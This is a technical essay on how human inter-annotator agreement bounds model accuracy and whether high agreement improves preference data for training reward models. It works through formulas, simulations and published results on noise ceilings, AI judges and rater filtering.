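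The range assumes that the model has no information about who gave the label. If raters are divided into groups with firm and opposite tastes, a model that is given each rater's group can exceed the upper limit.

### A claim without a source

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of the claim that human agreement limits how well a model can perform. They quote six papers that state it as fact, but neither they nor a professional search service found a source that established it. They found 20 language-processing systems that scored higher than human agreement on the same task. Some of these counterexamples are weak, because researchers usually measured the system with F1, which isn't corrected for chance, and human agreement with a different statistic, such as kappa.

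Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same statistics for both. They simulated two people who sorted items into two classes with a lot of random error, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, kappa was about 0.16 between the two people and 0.35 between the model and a person. This is consistent with the formula, since the best chance-corrected accuracy lies between kappa and its square root, which here is 0.40.

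The two simulated people followed identical rules, so they could equally represent one person who labels everything twice. A rater's agreement with their own earlier choices therefore doesn't limit a model's accuracy either. In further simulations, the two people had different thresholds or made fewer random errors, and the model's accuracy still often exceeded their agreement with each other. It fell short when the model had too little of the information the people used.

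Across the first set of simulations, the model did better when the two people agreed more (correlation 0.48). Richie and colleagues suggest this may be why the ceiling claim seems plausible.

### Majority votes and filtered labels

The limit also depends on which labels the model has to predict. The next table shows the best possible accuracy for the two extreme datasets with 72% agreement.

| Label to predict | Unanimous pairs and coin flips | 83–17 split on every pair |
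|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 72% | 83% |
| Majority of three raters | 72% | 92% |
| Majority of five raters | 72% | 96% |
| Only pairs on which three raters all agree | 88% | 99% |

Majority votes raise only the upper limit. In the last row, a perfect model can still score as low as 88%, because some unanimous votes are random guesses that happened to match. Agreement on filtered labels can therefore overstate what a model could achieve.

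Lv and colleagues' labels are majority votes of three experts, so the best possible accuracy is between 71% and 92%. Their best model reached 65.7%. They conclude that it closed most of the gap between chance and this ceiling, and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs. The model closed almost three quarters of the gap if the ceiling is 71%, but only a little more than a third if it is 92%, in which case most of the remaining error comes from the model.

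### Have reward models reached the limit?

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models could predict the choices of raters whose labels were not used in training. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this for every group. The models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by raters in the held-out group.

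The first figure is almost the same as the 72.6% agreement among the raters. If that agreement rate also applies to the test comparisons, the highest accuracy a model could reach is somewhere between 73% and 84%. The models had learned everything they could from the labels only if the data were close to the mix of unanimous pairs and pairs on which raters split evenly.

The held-out result is easier to interpret. Another rater would have predicted a new person's choices about 73% of the time, three points better than the reward models did, so the models could still have learned more about the preferences that raters share. The drop in the models' accuracy from 72.4% to 69.6% also suggests that they had learned some preferences specific to their training groups, although memorization could explain part of the drop if the first test reused training comparisons.

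Recent reward models have improved a lot on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier open reward models that scored between 59% and 64%, close to typical human agreement. The best model in the paper's own series scored 79.8%, well above where a ceiling set by that agreement would be.

The formula also works in reverse, because a model's accuracy sets a minimum for human agreement:

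A ≥ ½ + 2 × (accuracy − ½)²

For a model to reach 79.8% accuracy, people who vote on such pairs must agree with each other at least 68% of the time. This holds only if each label is one person's choice and the model wasn't trained on any of the test pairs.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

Several recent studies estimate a noise ceiling, the best score a model could get given the noise in the human labels. The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

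*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, converts 71.69% agreement on a three-way judgment into a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9%. It assumes that every item is equally noisy, which gives the top of the possible range. With K options, the top is

(1 + √((K − 1)(K × A − 1))) / K

As a check, the study uses this noise model to predict how often three raters all agree, and the prediction is close to the observed 59.0%. But other datasets would pass the same check. For example, raters could be unanimous on 48% of items, choose at random between two options on 39%, and choose at random among all three on 13%. Both agreement figures would be the same, yet no model could exceed 71.7% accuracy.

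*TripScore* also estimates that its model would match a noise-free answer 68.9% of the time. It divides this by 83.9% and concludes that the model achieves 82.1% of the ceiling. But under the study's own assumptions, a perfect model would match the noise-free answer every time. The 83.9% is how often a typical rater would match it, so the ratio compares the model with a typical rater.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had five professional designers compare each pair of AI-generated designs. They voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. *TASTE* reports a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1% and describes it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But its formula is the share of all five votes that went to the more popular design, so it counts the designer's own vote and would average 69% even if all five voted at random.

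Leaving out the designer's own vote makes a large difference when the vote is 3–2. A designer on the winning side then faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and one on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other image. If a tie counts as half a match, one designer agrees with the majority of the other four only 60% of the time overall. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on their data reached 61.1%, which is about as good as another designer, though well below 74.1%.

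A study can report both an upper and a lower bound on the noise ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares each participant's judgments with the group average, including that participant in the average for the upper bound and leaving them out for the lower. For the designers, the corresponding bounds are 74% and 60%.

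Any two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs. From that figure alone, the highest accuracy a model could reach when predicting one designer's label is between 58% and 69%. Five votes per pair also show how much agreement varies from pair to pair, which narrows the range to roughly 63–69% if the five designers are interchangeable.

For graded scores, the usual ceiling on a model's correlation with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated images for how safe they looked, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. A perfect model could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.37 with one person's ratings. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling rises to 0.737. The study's model reached about 0.26, so noise in the ratings accounts for only part of its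 low score.

### When AI judges agree with people more than people do

On MT-Bench comparisons without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. *TaP* found the same pattern with ties allowed, when three PhD students and several language models judged the same pairs.

| Student | Average agreement with the other two | With GPT-4 | With DeepSeek V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
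| 1 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 88.6% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 83.6% | 82.3% |

On average, the students agreed with each other 78.4% of the time and with GPT-4 83.7% of the time. The formula for three options gives an upper limit of 88% for a judge's average agreement with the students, so GPT-4's result is well within that limit.

*TaP* presents these figures as evidence that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. They suggest that the models often choose what most people would choose, but a judge can do that without being good at assessing answers. Suppose 80% of raters pick the longer answer in every pair, regardless of content. Two raters would agree 68% of the time on average, and a program that only counts words would agree with raters 80% of the time. The models in *TaP* also agreed with each other on about 90% to 96% of pairs, which could come from shared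 habits as well as shared good judgment.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They take three human labels per item, replace one with an AI judge's label, and check whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. With their default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and in 49 of those the AI label raised alpha. On MultiPref, replacing one human label per item with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33.

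Omar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the AI is a better choice than another person from the same pool. They could check this on one dataset, photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

That is good evidence for tasks with a right answer that people usually know, and here the average person was right 94% of the time. It is much weaker evidence for preferences, because an AI judge can raise alpha by siding with the majority. When the researchers simulated two groups who wanted different things, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed a much smaller group rarely did. For studies of differing perspectives, they therefore offer a stricter version of the test, which a judge fails if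 it raises agreement too much.

Even when a right answer exists, agreement with people measures accuracy only indirectly. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on its accuracy against the truth. The bound fails if the model has learned people's shared mistakes and so matches their labels more often than it matches the truth.

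### Looking at where the errors fall

A developer can learn more about the limit on accuracy by reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split (two-to-one) votes. In Lv and colleagues' data, a perfect model would match half of the split votes if all the disagreement came from coin flips, but 83% of them if every pair had the same p. If a model reliably beats 50% on the split votes, the limit must be above 71%.

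A model's errors are harder to blame on the raters when the raters were unanimous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, an AI judge matched the people 93% of the time with a two-way scale but only 63% with a graded one. Human disagreement can't explain the lower figure. The judge may have used the grades differently from the people or missed distinctions that all five saw.

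*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models disagreed with people mainly on texts that also divided people, and concluded that much of this disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. That pattern alone is weak evidence for the conclusion, because any fairly good model will match fewer individual labels when people are split. But the models also disagreed with each other much more on those texts. This is better evidence that the texts themselves were hard to classify, because it doesn't depend on scoring the models against human labels.

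## Does higher agreement mean better preference data?

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether another rater would give the same label. Developers also need validity, which is whether the label reflects what the developer or the user cares about. Random labels can't be valid, but raters can agree perfectly on labels that measure the wrong thing. In experiments so far, reward models do badly when most of their training pairs are disputed, but keeping only pairs that all raters agree on brings little or no further gain.

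### When everyone picks the longer answer

Suppose a developer wants raters to choose the more accurate answer, and the longer answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs. Every rater on one team always picks the longer answer. Raters on another team check the facts, and each picks the more accurate answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is longer.

| | Team that picks the longer answer | Team that checks facts |
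|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 100% | 68% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.36 |
| Correct labels | 70% | 80% |
| Correct when the shorter answer is more accurate | 0% | 80% |
| Correct majority votes of three | 70% | 90% |

The first team agrees perfectly but produces worse labels, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to score answers by length. Filtering by agreement can also make a mixed pool of raters worse. If most raters pick the longer answer, a careful rater agrees with them only 62% of the time, so a developer who drops raters with low agreement will drop the careful ones.

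Real raters are less extreme. In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after controlling for length. That five-point difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was only 0.08, so the raters can't have agreed mainly by rewarding length.

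Developers can look for such cues directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which trains chatbots to play characters in social conversations, compares the length, formatting and emoji use of chosen and rejected answers. Emoji use rose sharply in one version of the chatbot. The reward model scored that version's answers higher than the old version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%.

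### The case for high agreement

In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues call agreement "crucial for model training" because noisy labels can obscure what earns a high score. They base this on "initial explorations" but report no results from them.

The main HelpSteer2 results offer some indirect evidence that higher agreement means better preference data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, a model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 88.8% of the time. The same base model reached 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rating per answer. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its answers came from stronger, more varied models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement. On a separate set of tests from older datasets, the three trained models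 scored between 66.5% and 68.8%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored lowest.

Disagreement is also a concern because, in Liu and colleagues' early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. One possible explanation is that opposite tastes cancel out. If half the raters want detail and half want brevity, but all slightly favor bullet points, the preference for bullet points is the only consistent pattern the model can learn.

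### Dropping doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their training data generally made reward models less accurate. For each rater, they estimated how confident the rater had to be for their labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that confidence threshold were less useful, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters with lower agreement didn't help either, perhaps because the researchers had already trained everyone and fired the weakest performers.

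Doubtful labels can still help if their errors are random. The information in a label grows roughly with the square of the gap between its chance of being right and 50%, so a label that is right 60% of the time carries about a ninth as much information as one that is right 80% of the time. But if doubtful labels share a bias, adding more of them strengthens the bias.

### A direct test on summaries

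Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement in the training data affects a reward model. They took the OpenAI summary comparisons that more than one rater had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each:

- the pairs with the highest agreement
- the pairs with the lowest agreement
- a selection that reproduced the spread of agreement in the original data
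- a random sample

Agreement on a pair ranged from an 11–11 split to all 22 raters choosing the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels learned fastest and was the most accurate. The one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

They also compared the models' scores for news summaries with expert ratings of four qualities. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column averages the other four.

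| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarizer and measured how much its summaries overlapped with human-written ones. The spread set gave the best results before overfitting began, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. The high-agreement set did not improve two of the three overlap measures.

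Gooding and Mansoor conclude that preference data with a range of agreement levels is better than data with maximum agreement, because pairs with an obvious winner may teach a model only superficial differences. There is convincing evidence against training mostly on disputed pairs, whose labels are close to random.

The advantage of a spread of agreement levels over high agreement is less certain. The test pairs were a random sample, which favors training sets with a similar mix. The spread and random sets also had nearly the same distribution of agreement, yet their correlations for factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. So something other than agreement, such as which 2,000 pairs happened to be in the set, can produce differences of that size.

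### Newer tests

*CharacterFlywheel* includes a more controlled experiment. Three raters compared each pair of chatbot answers on how engaging they were, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the same labels. The table shows the accuracy of a reward model that compares two answers directly.

| Training labels | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
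| None (before training) | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The three versions did almost equally well, and a reward model that scores each answer separately gave a similar result. Collecting one label per pair costs a third as much as collecting three, so a developer with this kind of data has little reason to pay for unanimous training labels.

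Agreement was more useful for testing. Training raised accuracy by five or six points on unanimous pairs but by only about two on single labels, where noise hides much of the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues likewise used only higher-confidence labels to choose between reward models. But a test of only unanimous pairs doesn't measure performance on disputed ones. The *CharacterFlywheel* team also warns that tasks that depend on facts may need stricter agreement than subjective qualities like engagement.

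*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares training on majority labels with training on the share of votes for each answer. For a small Llama model, training on majority labels gave higher RewardBench accuracy with MultiPref data (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy with HelpSteer3 data (77.7% against 79.4%). Majority labels tended to make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, probably because training on them treats a two-to-one vote as certain.

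Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. They trained models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways: keeping every rating, taking the majority, keeping only unanimous answers, using the first rating, or averaging. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting. Part of this benefit may come from having more data, because keeping all 5,475 ratings of the 1,761 answers gives about three times as many training labels as using one label per answer.

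### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often form preferences on the spot.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues called a rater inconsistent when the rater's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The PluriHarms cases all come from seven pairs of prompts, and the two prompts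 in a pair did not always mean the same thing.

For their best-known result, they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random group of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with ratios below the median scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

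Their appendix doesn't show how they got this figure. It describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters per prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the prompt is harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from only the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so if the simulation covered all of them, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped 11.3% of the labels. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from.

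The claim that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points also seems overstated. The two halves differ by 13.2 points, so removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6.

Even an 11% change would matter for a safety dataset, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. A rater who gives every privacy prompt the same score has a ratio of zero, while one who distinguishes harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones has a higher ratio. The filter could therefore remove the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee validity, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than judging abstract values, so this problem may affect comparison labels less.

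### Noise or differences in taste?

Some researchers see disagreement mainly as noise to reduce. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the samples in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, and warns that reward models memorize the errors. Raters do make mistakes, but 39% is hard to reconcile with measured agreement. If raters picked the less popular answer 39% of the time, they would agree on at most 61% of pairs, and would reach 61% only if they were evenly split on 78% of pairs. De Langis and colleagues' raters agreed on about 62.5%. Many of the supposed errors must therefore be near-even splits or choices that most raters would make.

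Others see disagreement as information about differing tastes and values. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave written reasons. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be good answers to when Malaysia became independent, depending on whether the question is about Malaya or the larger federation.

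The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. A person can also accept two answers and still prefer one of them. The written reasons are better evidence because they show that some people had a coherent local or practical basis for their choice.

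Which view is right depends partly on whether raters are meant to apply the developer's judgment or to represent the public. As Coyne notes, the InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", so for their purposes it was an error when a rater's taste differed from theirs.

The task and the software can cause disagreement too. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters first chose the best of five summaries, then used a new tool to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Their average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items as they got used to the tool.

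Three labels per item are too few to tell these causes apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that a two-to-one split could mean a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. Three kinds of extra data would help.

| Cause of disagreement | Same rater judges the pair again | Rater's choices on other pairs | Written reason |
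|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Often changes their choice | No clear pattern | Doesn't fit the answers |
| Near-tie | Changes about half the time | No clear pattern | Mentions a minor difference |
| Different taste | Usually makes the same choice | Similar preferences, such as for short answers | Names a quality that some users want |

Looking for patterns in a rater's choices requires an identifier for each rater, which can be anonymous. The reasons raters write down may not be the real ones, since people can invent a reason after choosing.

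Repeat labels are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a rater who is consistent 75% of the time is about 19 points, which is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful raters.

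Repeat labels wouldn't identify the team that always picks the longer answer, because its members would make the same choices again. To detect this bias, the developer needs pairs in which someone has checked the facts and found the shorter answer more accurate.
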